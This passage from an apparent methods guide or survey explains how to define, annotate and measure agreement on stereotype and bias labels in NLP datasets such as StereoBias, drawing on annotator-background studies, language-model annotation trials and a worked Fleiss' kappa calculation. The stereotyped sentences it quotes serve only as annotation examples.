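| My friend is Ghanaian. He is good at sports. | No | No |

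The first two passages both make a flat generalisation about a large group and repeat a familiar belief, so "stereotype" is the obvious label for both. Their different bias labels are much harder to explain.

If bias means unfair treatment, as in the hiring example, neither sentence is biased, because neither recommends any treatment. If bias means disparaging a group, the sentence about women is the clearer case, because being unable to drive is a failing, while not caring for nature is only a preference. That definition would reverse the published labels. If every generalisation about a group is unfair, both sentences are biased.

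Other rules fit the first two sentences but not the rest. The annotators may have found the noun "Blacks" disrespectful in itself, but that wouldn't explain why the sentences about "gay men" and "Italians", which are ordinary terms, are also labelled as biased. The annotators can't have exempted remarks about gender, because the sentence about Sally is labelled as biased.

The annotators were probably unsure where unfairness begins, so the votes on similar sentences went different ways. This would also fit the lower kappa for bias. A rule that claims about a lack of skill don't count as bias would fit all six labels too, but it is hard to see why anyone would want it. Six examples are too few to settle the matter, and one of the labels could be a mistake.

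### A short decision sequence

A team could label pairs like this by answering five questions. The first four determine the stereotype label, and the fifth separately determines the bias label.

1. Is the passage about people? If it names a group only in connection with a place, an animal or an object, choose "no stereotype" and go to question 5.
2. Does it state or imply that the members of a social group share a trait, habit or role? If not, choose "no stereotype" and go to question 5.
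3. Was this a common belief about the group in the country and period that the guidelines name? If not, choose "no stereotype" and go to question 5.
4. Does the author present the belief as true? If so, choose "stereotype". If the author only reports or rejects it, choose "no stereotype".
5. Does the author present a person or group as better or worse than others, or call for treating them so, because of who they are and not what they have done? If so, choose "bias".

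Under these rules, "Women don't know how to drive" is both a stereotype and biased. The sentence about nature is a stereotype but not biased, because it presents Black people as different but not as worse. The passage about tigers gets neither label. The sentence about Sally gets both, because "like a little girl" implies that girls are easily frightened or hurt.

Some teams will dislike the result for the sentence about nature. They could argue that the belief makes Black people seem out of place in parks and the countryside, which is unfair even if it isn't an insult. They can change question 5 to include beliefs that would limit what people do or where they feel welcome. Both sentences would then be labelled biased. Either version is defensible, as long as annotators know which one applies before they start.

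### Hard cases and the rules that datasets have adopted

Annotators can still disagree when they follow this sequence, mostly at questions 2, 4 and 5. Guidelines need an explicit rule for each recurring problem, and existing datasets provide several to choose from.

Annotators disagree about positive stereotypes because the statements sound kind. Shejole and Bhattacharyya count them as stereotypes because praise can restrict people by creating expectations they feel they have to meet. Panda, Anil and Shukla (2026), in *IndRegBias*, applied a similar rule to 25,000 comments about Indian regions and their residents. A comment such as "Himachalis are very simple" counts as biased, but annotators give it the lowest of three severity scores. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, had annotators choose between separate labels for positive and negative stereotypes in Reddit posts.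 Separate labels are the most flexible option because anyone who wants only the negative stereotypes can filter out the rest.

Quotation and counter-speech (replies that argue against a prejudice) contain the same words as the prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues told annotators that text which mentions a stereotype without endorsing it may not be stereotyping, as in "I don't get why people say women should stay in the kitchen". Sun removed quotations, counter-speech and ambiguous posts before annotation. This makes labelling easier, but a detector trained on the remaining sentences doesn't learn to distinguish mentioning a prejudice from endorsing it. Shejole and Bhattacharyya report that two older detectors, trained on data derived from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, classified "Not all Muslims are violent" as a stereotype. One sentence doesn't show how common the error is, but a detector that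 made it often would flag people for opposing prejudice.

Sarcasm raises the same problem less visibly, because the words don't state the author's real view. *IndRegBias* counts satire as mild bias and negative stereotypes "with intent to mock" as moderate bias, the next level up. Most satire about a region mocks somebody, so the two definitions overlap, and annotators could reasonably choose either. Sap and colleagues avoided this by asking about offensiveness and intent separately, so annotators could mark a joke as offensive but not intended to offend. They still had to guess the intention, and agreed on it 75% of the time.

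Statements about one person are probably the most common difficulty in StereoBias, because so many StereoSet items describe a single character. The published labels for these statements vary. The passage about the Ghanaian friend who is good at sports gets no stereotype label, but one about an Asian medical student whose parents pushed him into medicine does, although both attach a familiar belief to one member of a group. Neither could be a stereotype in StereoDetect, which classes opinions about individuals as bias. Fleisig and colleagues accept that a remark about one person can be stereotyping, but they had annotators record whether the text targets an individual or generalises about a group. They consider "Women are terrible at math" more harmful than "Sally is terrible at math", because it extends the claim to all women.

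As a compromise, the guidelines could label a remark about one person only if the wording connects the trait to the group, for instance through "because", "typical" or a comparison. The sentence about the Ghanaian friend would remain unlabelled, as would the one about the medical student, unless the guidelines treated the mention of his ethnicity as a sufficient connection. The rule would miss some insinuations, but annotators could point to the words that justify their choice.

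Annotation guidelines need a rule for true statements about groups because a stereotype can resemble a statistic. Blodgett and colleagues found a StereoSet item that follows a sentence about Afghanistan's border with "Most people there are Muslim", which is true. Under StereoDetect's annotation guidelines, a statement about a group is neutral if it contains no opinion and doesn't overgeneralise, whether or not it is correct. One neutral example is the false claim that "Crimean Tatars are a Central African ethnic group". Annotators therefore have less fact-checking to do, but the same guidelines also require neutral sentences to be based on factual information or reputable sources, which a false claim can't be. It would be clearer to drop that condition and ask only whether the sentence makes a checkable claim about numbers, origins or laws, or judges what the people are like.

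Accurate statements can still be used selectively, as when someone quotes a correct crime figure to suggest that a whole group is dangerous. Annotators can recognise this only if the passage includes the suggestion, so the guidelines should tell them to judge the conclusion rather than the figure.

Missing context affects all these cases. The same sentence can be an insult from a stranger and a joke from a member of the targeted group. Sap and colleagues therefore asked whether the speaker seemed to belong to that group, but annotators could rarely tell. Annotators agreed 94% of the time, mainly because almost everyone answered no, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17. *COBRA Frames* (2023) goes further, describing a statement along seven dimensions, including the speaker's intent and the difference in power between the speaker and the target.

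Fleisig and colleagues knew where each text in the FairPrism project came from, so they could show annotators both what a person had written and how the language model replied. One person wrote "You're too pretty to be gay", and the model replied "Thank you!". The reply is harmless alone, but here it accepts a stereotype. Annotators therefore rated the person's text first, then recorded whether the reply agreed with, disagreed with or ignored any harm in it.

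The annotators also considered what the text was for. In half of the examples, the model continued a person's text instead of replying to it. For these, annotators marked whether the result would put them off using the system for emails or for creative writing. They made about 7,500 such judgements, objecting to the text only for emails in 1,394 and only for creative writing in 750, so more than a quarter of the judgements depended on the use.

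Paid workers invented the sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so there is no original context to recover. A team that reuses these sentences can only tell annotators what to assume, for example that a stranger posted the sentence online and meant it seriously. Otherwise, each annotator will imagine a different speaker.

### Yes or no, degrees and comparisons

Guideline writers choose the form of the label separately from the definition. A yes-or-no label is quick to give and easy to combine by vote, and it fits the way detectors are usually trained. But it gives a mild cliché the same label as a call for expulsion, and it forces annotators to choose yes or no on borderline sentences.

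A severity scale records how strong a bias is. Panda and colleagues asked whether a comment was biased and, if so, whether the bias was mild, moderate or severe. Of the 13,015 biased comments, about 29% were mild, 51% moderate and 20% severe. Two groups of three students labelled all the comments. Agreement between the groups, measured by Cohen's kappa (similar to Fleiss' kappa, but for two raters), was 0.91 for the yes-or-no question and 0.83 for severity and target region combined. The lower figure suggests that the finer judgements were harder, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from severity.

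A scale works only if every step measures the same thing. The mild level in IndRegBias combines slight bias, satire and positive stereotypes, which differ in kind as well as in strength. A user who doesn't regard positive stereotypes as bias can't remove them without relabelling about 3,800 mild comments. Fleisig and colleagues also used three steps (not at all, somewhat and very), but they used separate scales for stereotyping and demeaning text, so a high score has a clearer meaning.

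Combining several questions into one label causes a similar problem. Sun offered seven options: no stereotype, or a positive or negative stereotype about gender, race or religion. A post about Black women could belong under both gender and race, but annotators could choose only one. Sun kept only the 17,258 of 26,020 candidate posts for which all three annotators chose the same stereotype label. The rest included posts in which all three found a stereotype but disagreed about its category or whether it was positive.

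Annotators can also compare sentences instead of scoring them. In best–worst scaling, an annotator sees four sentences and picks the most and the least stereotyping. These two choices settle five of the six comparisons between pairs, all but the order of the middle two. Each sentence appears in several sets of four. Its score is the number of times annotators picked it as the most stereotyping minus the number of times they picked it as the least, all divided by the number of times it appeared. A sentence that appears eight times and is picked as the most stereotyping five times and the least once scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5.

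People often find it easier to say which of two sentences is worse than to decide whether to rate one of them 2 or 3. Comparisons also remove the differences between strict and lenient annotators, since everyone has to pick exactly one sentence at each end. But the scores are only relative. Annotators must still pick a "most stereotyping" sentence from four harmless ones, and no score marks where stereotypes begin. The pairs in CrowS-Pairs have the same problem. A team that needs a detector would have to add a yes-or-no question or choose a cut-off by hand.

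For a dataset like StereoBias, it would probably be enough to ask two yes-or-no questions with an "unsure" option and have annotators write down the belief they have in mind. Comparisons make more sense for research on how strongly sentences express a stereotype.

### Piloting and revising

No team can foresee every hard case, so the first version of the guidelines should be a draft. Sap and colleagues took their first set of questions from research on language and impoliteness, then ran several pilot studies. They revised the questions and the number of answer options based on where annotators disagreed. This may be why the question about intent has four options and the one about groups has only two.

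Shejole and Bhattacharyya worked more closely with individual annotators. They gave all three annotators the guidelines and practice sentences, and an expert checked the results and explained the errors to each annotator. These discussions also helped improve the guidelines. The method is thorough, but it can teach annotators to predict the expert's answers. The team should therefore test the final guidelines on someone who has read them but took no part in the discussions.

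A good pilot batch contains pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a claim about Sally and the same claim about women, or a stereotype and a sentence that quotes it. An annotator who labels the two sentences differently should be able to name the rule responsible. When annotators disagree with each other, it also helps to record the question where they diverged. For example, they may disagree about whether the belief in the sentence about Black people and nature is common, in which case they need information about the country. If they disagree about whether it is unfair, the team has to make question 5 more precise.

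Even experienced researchers can miss an overlap between categories. Blodgett and colleagues drew up their list of faults by having four of them examine the items independently, then compare notes and merge their categories. When the editor later applied the list, items that were unclear about which aspect of a group they concerned got mixed up with items whose sentences were about different topics. Blodgett and colleagues had to leave the category for unclear items out of their counts. A short trial with the editor might have revealed the confusion in time to reword the definitions.

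## Who the annotators are and how that changes the labels

Even with guidelines, annotators may have to judge for themselves whether a belief about a group is common in the United States. Their backgrounds affect what they know and how readily they call a remark unfair. A team's choice of annotators therefore affects its labels, even if everyone reads the same guidelines.

### What different annotators know

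Teams hire crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to learn how ordinary readers understand a text. Crowd workers are also easy to hire in large numbers. For *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), 180 workers on Mechanical Turk labelled documents as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. They had detailed instructions with examples, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.575, a little below the 0.62 for bias in StereoBias.

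Trained annotators know the project's definition better than crowd workers do because they practise applying it and get feedback, but they don't necessarily know more about the groups in the sentences. A team that needs such knowledge can hire subject experts, who should recognise the history behind a remark. Two specialists in American history, culture and politics labelled the dialogue of 35 films for the *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset* (2022). Their average kappa was 0.64, but they agreed less about stereotypes, possibly because they didn't know the history of some communities in the films.

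Members of a targeted group may know from experience how people use a remark against them and which words the group has reclaimed. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that annotators' characteristics seem to affect labels most when they match the subject of the text, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic posts. This is one reason to hire only women to label sexism, as the makers of the EDOS dataset did.

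Local knowledge also matters. For *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in language models, people from Bangladesh checked whether stereotypes researchers had documented were recognisable there. An outside expert could have read about a stereotype without knowing whether anyone still believed it.

### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swear words. The annotators gave their own opinions without a set definition, then answered questions about their identity, politics and attitudes. One set of questions measured racist beliefs, including denial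 that racial inequality exists.

The higher people scored for racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.574, so belief scores account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of these posts. The correlation with conservative politics was weaker, at −0.441. Race mattered less. Black annotators rated the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups didn't differ significantly on how racist the posts were, so choosing annotators by race alone would have missed most of the variation.

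The correlation may be so high partly because some posts resemble the questionnaire. One post plays down anti-Black racism, so people who deny racial inequality might agree with it. But the link also appeared in a second study with a broader sample of 571 posts, each rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators.

In that second study, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, but in the first study conservatives were more lenient than liberals towards anti-Black posts. Because the effect changes direction with the kind of post, a team can't correct for an annotator's politics by adjusting for how often that person answers yes overall.

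Annotators' opinions of the targeted group can also affect their labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) chose 56 posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, seven about each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. They asked 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate a typical member of each group on eight-point scales for intelligence, friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and then to label the posts using a short definition of hate speech.

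Annotators applied 3.0% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point they gave that group for intelligence, the researchers' measure of perceived competence. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the increase is about 23%, so someone who would mark three of the seven posts as hateful at the bottom would mark between three and four at the top. The other three ratings, combined into a measure of warmth, had no significant effect.

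Each extra point for competence also went with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe this as 25.2% higher odds for each point lost, but their coefficient implies about 34%. The effects may be smaller in an ordinary dataset, because clear posts leave less room for opinion. The study also can't show that the opinions caused the labels, since something else, such as general attitudes to prejudice, could influence both.

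### The same posts in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, collected labels for 1,580 English posts from people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa. Of these, 980 came from *Social Bias Frames*, and the rest came from online discussions in the four countries other than the United States. All the annotators read the same definition of hate speech. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

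The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Australia and the United Kingdom matched each other most often (83.7% of posts), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

Two groups of five from the same country would also disagree on some posts. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post and compared their majorities. The random groups agreed more often than the average pair of countries, by 2.58 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the differences between countries weren't just due to chance.

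Culture may not explain all the differences between the groups' labels. The team recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans through a service called Tictag, and everyone else through Prolific, another marketplace for paid tasks. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, and the study can't separate the effect of living in Singapore from that of working for Tictag.

Unfamiliar words caused some of the disagreements. One post used "pikey", a British slur for Travellers, and only the Australian majority considered it not hateful. But Lee and colleagues attribute most disagreements to sarcasm and to annotators' own views on divisive topics. A glossary in the guidelines would help annotators with unfamiliar slurs, but not with sarcasm or differences of opinion.

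### How little demographics predict about one person

Differences between demographic groups don't let a team predict how an individual annotator will label a sentence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in the labels given to the same text. Overall, pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and sharing a demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

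They divide each label into three parts:

label = baseline for the text + shift for the annotator's demographic profile + personal remainder

Averaging over many people shrinks the remainder but not the shift. If annotators judge independently, the variance of the average remainder is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance for one person and n is the number of people. Suppose about half of all annotators would call a sentence biased, and one group is 10 percentage points more likely to do so than another. The share of yes votes among three people has a standard deviation of about 29 points, so chance easily hides the 10-point difference. Among 400 people, it is 2.5 points, which is small enough for the difference to be visible.

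Language models' predictions showed the same pattern. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave models each annotator's demographic profile, predictions of individual labels barely improved. Predictions of the average across all annotators improved much more, cutting the mean squared error by up to a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that adding demographic information to a program that predicts each annotator's labels did not significantly improve its predictions. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's characteristics from a group average. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which characteristics such as age, gender, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

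These findings are compatible with the strong effect of racist beliefs in *Annotators with Attitudes*. Beliefs bear more directly on the judgement than demographics do, and the correlation used each person's average over five posts, which removes some of the remaining variation. Sap and colleagues recommend asking annotators a few questions about relevant attitudes and publishing the answers with the dataset.

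Demographic effects can still be large in particular cases. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributed 92% of the variation in sexism labels to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds of an annotator from Africa labelling a tweet as sexist were about one-seventeenth of those for the comparison group. The majority labels of men and women matched on 74% of tweets, which the study interprets as consistency between genders. The five-country study found almost the same figure for the pair of countries that agreed least. Without a comparison with random groups of annotators, 74% isn't evidence of either consistency or difference between groups.

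Similar people can also disagree a great deal. *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) describes a New Zealand study in which three men judged 285 computer-generated texts about people from different ethnic groups. All three were aged 20 to 40, had at least a master's degree and knew the country, and one was Māori. They labelled each text's portrayal of the person as positive, negative, neutral or unclear, and all three agreed on only 96 texts (34%). Their instructions contained a definition and two examples, which probably contributed to the low agreement.

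### Different thresholds

Two annotators can rank sentences from harmless to offensive in the same order and still have different thresholds for calling a sentence offensive. This happened to Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* when a new annotator joined their team of psychology professors and doctoral students who specialised in stigma. In the next round of 150 news and Reddit texts, the newcomer marked 66.7% as stigmatising, while the two experienced annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Three-way agreement fell from 62% of texts in the previous round to 39%.

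The newcomer disagreed with one colleague on 69 texts and with the other on 67, almost always by marking a text that the colleague had not. Based on how many texts each person marked, the reverse happened at most seven times with either colleague. This suggests that the newcomer had a lower threshold for marking a text, because careless labelling would have produced more disagreements in the other direction.

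One person's threshold can affect many final labels. In a majority vote among three annotators, the newcomer would have decided the label for about 46 of the 150 texts, those on which the other two disagreed. Baes and colleagues resolved the disagreements through discussion instead, revised the guidelines and had the annotators practise on borderline cases before the next round.

The experienced annotators agreed with each other more, but they had also worked together on earlier rounds, so the newcomer wasn't necessarily wrong. The project didn't directly include the perspectives of people with mental illness, which the team lists as a limitation, so its results can't show which threshold is closer to theirs.

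Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, found that agreement depended heavily on who was in the team. Their annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. Different teams of three labelled different batches under the same guidelines, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753. The team of annotators 1, 2 and 3 had the two highest values, and the team of annotators 3, 4 and 5 had the two lowest.

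Different groups labelled different tweets, so some batches could have been harder than others. But all five annotators also labelled a shared set of 186 tweets, on which annotators 1, 2 and 3 again agreed more closely with each other than with the other two. This is stronger evidence that agreement depended on who was annotating. Team membership doesn't explain all the variation, though, because alpha for annotators 2, 3 and 4 ranged from 0.324 to 0.544 across the three batches they labelled together.

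### Indian annotators and American stereotypes

Indian annotators judged mostly American sentences for StereoBias, and Tomar and colleagues don't estimate how much this affected the labels. The risk of mislabelling is greatest for sentences that rely on a stereotype without stating it as a general claim, because recognising an allusion takes local knowledge. A sentence like "Gay men are vain" is easier to label because it openly generalises about a group.

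The annotators' background may have affected the labels for a sentence about a date with a football player who was "really dumb and strong". Many Americans would recognise the "dumb jock", a stock character in films and television, but the final labels are "bias" and "no stereotype". The annotators may not have known the stereotype, or they may have decided that a remark about one man doesn't count as one. The other published labels don't show which explanation is right, because the annotators labelled remarks about one person inconsistently.

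Indian annotators may also have known more than the American writers about some subjects. StereoBias includes the passage "Brahmin is a class in Hinduism. Only perfect people reach this class", which Tomar and colleagues give as an example of both bias and stereotyping. An annotator who knows that people are born into a caste can judge the passage better.

*IndiBias* (2024), a dataset of Indian stereotypes, used three Indian annotators, two Hindu and one Muslim, to judge whether pairs of a group and a trait were stereotypes. They knew Indian society, but one Muslim can't represent the views of all Indian Muslims.

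Three people who all miss the same allusion will agree, so the kappa of 0.77 for stereotypes in StereoBias doesn't rule out a cultural effect. The five-country study doesn't provide an estimate of that effect, because it concerned hate speech and didn't include India. To test for it directly, a group of Americans and a second group of Indians could relabel a few hundred of the sentences. If the Americans differed from the original labels much more than the second Indian group did, nationality would be a likely reason.

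### Screening, training and working conditions

Screening can remove careless annotators, but it can also remove people who disagree with the researchers. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues excluded 371 of their 1,228 recruits, mostly for failing a check based on three posts, two plainly hateful under the definition and one purely informational. Such clear cases test attention and understanding, whereas contested sentences would partly select people for their opinions. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their analysis with all the recruits.

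Training doesn't always produce agreement. Some of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotator groups agreed poorly even after a qualification task, a two-hour introduction to argumentation theory, a group review of the guidelines and a practice batch with feedback. The annotators also reported that their work became much worse after about two hours a day, so teams should plan for short sessions.

Agreement among annotators counts as evidence only if they work independently. Pastor and Oostdijk had two more people check the labels after seeing the original answers. These checkers agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed among themselves, so the team left the checkers' votes out of the agreement figures.

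Pay varies, and many projects don't state it precisely. Baes and colleagues paid their doctoral students 40 US dollars an hour for 50 hours, while Tomar and colleagues say only that they paid fairly. Paying by the sentence gives annotators a reason to hurry.

Reading offensive text for weeks can be distressing. Annotators for *BanglaBBQ* gave written consent after a briefing on the harmful content, and the *IndiBias* team held regular discussions to limit exposure. Tomar and colleagues let annotators skip distressing sentences. This is a reasonable protection, but it can affect the labels, because the people most hurt by a sentence may not vote on it. Teams should report how many sentences annotators skipped and, if possible, have someone else label them.

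### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use language models to label text. In May 2026, Baes and colleagues compared four models' answers with their team's final labels for 470 texts, 87 of which (18.5%) the team had labelled as stigmatising. With a short prompt that contained no definition, GPT-5.5 marked about 57% of the texts as stigmatising. It found 86% of the texts the team had labelled that way, but the team agreed on only 28% of the texts it marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked about 39%, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash also marked too many.

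The models often labeled texts as stigmatizing because the subject was negative, even when the writer's attitude was not. Some did this with a question about whether cannabis could lead to schizophrenia, for example. They also missed subtler stigma, such as a post in which a mother dismisses her child's ADHD as an excuse. On average, they were wrong on about 24% of the texts that the human annotators had found easy and 51% of those the annotators had found hard.

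Adding a definition, examples and the annotators' decision rules made Claude mark fewer texts as stigmatising. It marked about 17% of the texts, close to the human rate, but found only 36% of the stigmatising ones, down from 66%. A model can therefore match the annotators' overall rate without choosing the same texts.

The way the team selected its texts probably exaggerated these errors compared with a random sample, though the direction of the errors is still informative. In one round, the team used another OpenAI model to find texts that seemed stigmatising, and people then rejected many of them. In another, it chose texts on which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 disagreed.

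*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) compared Claude with two people who labelled parliamentary speeches. The table shows Cohen's kappa for hostile sexism, benevolent sexism (patronising but outwardly kind) and any form of sexism.

| Comparison | Hostile | Benevolent | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people, before they settled their differences | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Claude and the final human labels | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

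Claude's higher values don't show that it annotated better than either person. The first row compares the two people's independent judgements, while the second compares Claude's labels with those the two people had settled together, which should contain fewer individual mistakes. Even so, Claude agreed only moderately with the final labels.

In *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) used five models to analyse the wording of stereotyping sentences. The models were good at identifying how a sentence named a group but sometimes poor at identifying what the sentence associated with that group. GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B did best, and giving the models more examples improved the results.

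Examples also helped the smaller models that Tomar and colleagues tested against the human labels in StereoSet. Without examples, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.32 and 0.55 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "stereotype" and "no stereotype"). With five examples, they scored between 0.65 and 0.69. Much larger models are now available, so these scores are a poor guide to current performance.

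In the five-country study, the models from 2023 tended to match labels from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States more closely than those from Singapore and South Africa. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on texts with the same content in standard American English and in African American English, and found that the models' labels reproduced racial stereotypes. A team that used such a model to label bias could therefore introduce the model's own bias into the labels.

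Using several models may not solve this, since they may share the same tendency, as all four did when they overestimated stigma. Their agreement would then look like reliability. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends treating a model annotator as part of the measuring instrument. In practice, a team should publish the exact model and prompt and compare the model's labels with those of several groups of people, including the groups that the sentences describe.

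## Computing Fleiss' kappa and reading the number

Many bias datasets report agreement as a single value of Fleiss' kappa, often with an adjective such as "substantial". Kappa depends only on observed agreement and chance agreement, and can be calculated by hand. When a paper doesn't state how many sentences the annotators disagreed about, a reader can often estimate the number by working backwards from kappa.

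Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that observed agreement alone is hard to compare between tasks. Two people guessing at random will match half the time with two labels, but only a third of the time with three. If they each call 95% of sentences biased without reading them, they will match on about 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

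### The formula and a worked example

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this as follows:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here κ is kappa, Aₒ is observed agreement and Aₑ is chance agreement. The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 0.6 means they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. It doesn't mean that they agreed on 60% of the sentences, or that 60% of the labels are correct.

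Suppose three annotators read ten sentences and answer yes or no to whether each contains a stereotype.

| Votes | Sentences | Agreement on each | Yes votes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Two yes, one no | 2 | 1/3 | 4 |
| One yes, two no | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Three no | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Agreement on a single sentence, Aᵢ, is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label. If n is the number of annotators and y is the number who said yes, then

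Aᵢ = [y(y − 1) + (n − y)(n − y − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

For a sentence with two yes votes and one no, this is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3. With more than two labels, the numerator has one such term for each label. When three people choose between two labels, at least two of them always agree, so Aᵢ can't fall below 1/3 in this example.

Observed agreement is the average over the ten sentences:

Aₒ = (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80

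Chance agreement depends on p, the prevalence of yes, which is the share of all votes that are yes. The annotators cast 30 votes, 17 of them yes, so p = 0.567. Two votes drawn at random in these proportions are both yes with probability p² and both no with probability (1 − p)². The sum is chance agreement:

Aₑ = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.321 + 0.188 = 0.509

Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509) = 0.593. The chance agreement of 0.509 is a benchmark, roughly the agreement that would result from shuffling the same 30 votes among the ten sentences. It doesn't imply that anyone guessed.

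### From kappa to the number of split sentences

With three annotators and two labels, a reader who knows kappa and p can work out how many sentences were split. Let s be the share of split sentences. Agreement is 1 on every unanimous sentence and 1/3 on every split one, so

Aₒ = (1 − s) + s/3 = 1 − 2s/3

Chance agreement, p² + (1 − p)², can also take the form 1 − 2p(1 − p). Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

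κ = 1 − s / [3p(1 − p)]

and therefore

s = 3p(1 − p)(1 − κ)

In the worked example, this is 3 × 0.567 × 0.433 × 0.407 = 0.30, which matches the three split sentences out of ten.

StereoBias also had three annotators and yes-or-no labels, so the formula applies to it. The table shows the percentages that its two published kappas would imply at different values of p. Tomar and colleagues did not report these percentages.

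| Share of yes votes | Split on bias (κ = 0.6239) | Split on stereotype (κ = 0.7714) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 17% |
| 70% or 30% | 24% | 14% |
| 80% or 20% | 18% | 11% |
| 90% or 10% | 10% | 6% |

The first row is a maximum, because p(1 − p) is largest when the votes are evenly balanced. So at most about 1,410 of the 5,012 sentences were split on bias, and at most about 860 on stereotype. These figures assume three votes per sentence, although annotators could skip sentences.

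The true numbers are probably lower, since Tomar and colleagues mention class imbalance in the dataset. Their paper charts the final labels but doesn't state the share of yes votes. Each split sentence has only one vote against its final label, so the share of yes votes differs from the share of yes labels by at most a third of the share of split sentences, or about 9 percentage points for bias.

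The table also shows that a lower kappa doesn't always mean more disagreement. If 90% of the votes on bias were yes and the votes on stereotype were evenly balanced, annotators would have split on 10% of sentences for bias and 17% for stereotype, even though kappa is lower for bias. If the share of yes votes was similar for both labels, they split about 1.6 times as often on bias as on stereotype.

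### Why lopsided labels lower kappa

Suppose three annotators label 100 sentences, nearly all of which contain a stereotype. They all say yes to 87 sentences and no to one, and split two to one in favour of yes on the other 12. Observed agreement is high, at 0.92, but 285 of the 300 votes are yes, so p is 0.95 and chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is therefore only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. If the votes had been evenly balanced, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

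Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described this effect as a paradox. Artstein and Poesio accept that it is surprising but consider the low value justified. Reliable annotators can tell the categories apart. Agreement on a very common label is weak evidence of that, because annotators who give nearly every item that label will also agree, so the test of reliability is whether they agree on the rare label.

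The annotators in the example do badly on that test. They cast 15 no votes, and 12 of those were the only no vote on their sentence. When one annotator voted no, each of the other two also voted no only 20% of the time. A team that needed to find the sentences without stereotypes couldn't rely on these annotators, despite their 92% agreement.

Real annotations can show the same pattern. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had two annotators check 50 news articles for nine kinds of wording that could trigger a cognitive bias in readers. One was the "bandwagon effect", which makes a claim more credible by presenting it as popular. The annotators agreed on whether this trigger was present for 45 of the 50 articles, but their Cohen's kappa was 0.23. One marked three articles and the other marked four. Since they disagreed on five articles, they must have marked only one in common, so 44 of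 the 45 agreements were on articles where neither found the trigger.

A low kappa for a rare label is also very uncertain. If those two annotators had marked two articles in common instead of one, with the same totals, kappa would have been 0.54. They marked too few articles with this trigger to show whether their agreement on it was poor.

Prevalence depends on which sentences a team collects, so that choice can change kappa even when no annotator changes a vote. Suppose the team adds 100 obviously neutral sentences to the 100 above, and all three annotators vote no on every one. Observed agreement rises from 0.92 to 0.96, p falls to 0.475, and kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.92, although the annotators are no better at judging the original sentences.

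The neutral sentences in StereoBias may have raised its kappas in this way. A team can prevent most of the confusion by publishing how many sentences received zero, one, two and three yes votes. Those four counts are enough to calculate observed agreement, prevalence and kappa. Publishing them separately for each source would show whether the neutral sentences raised the kappas.
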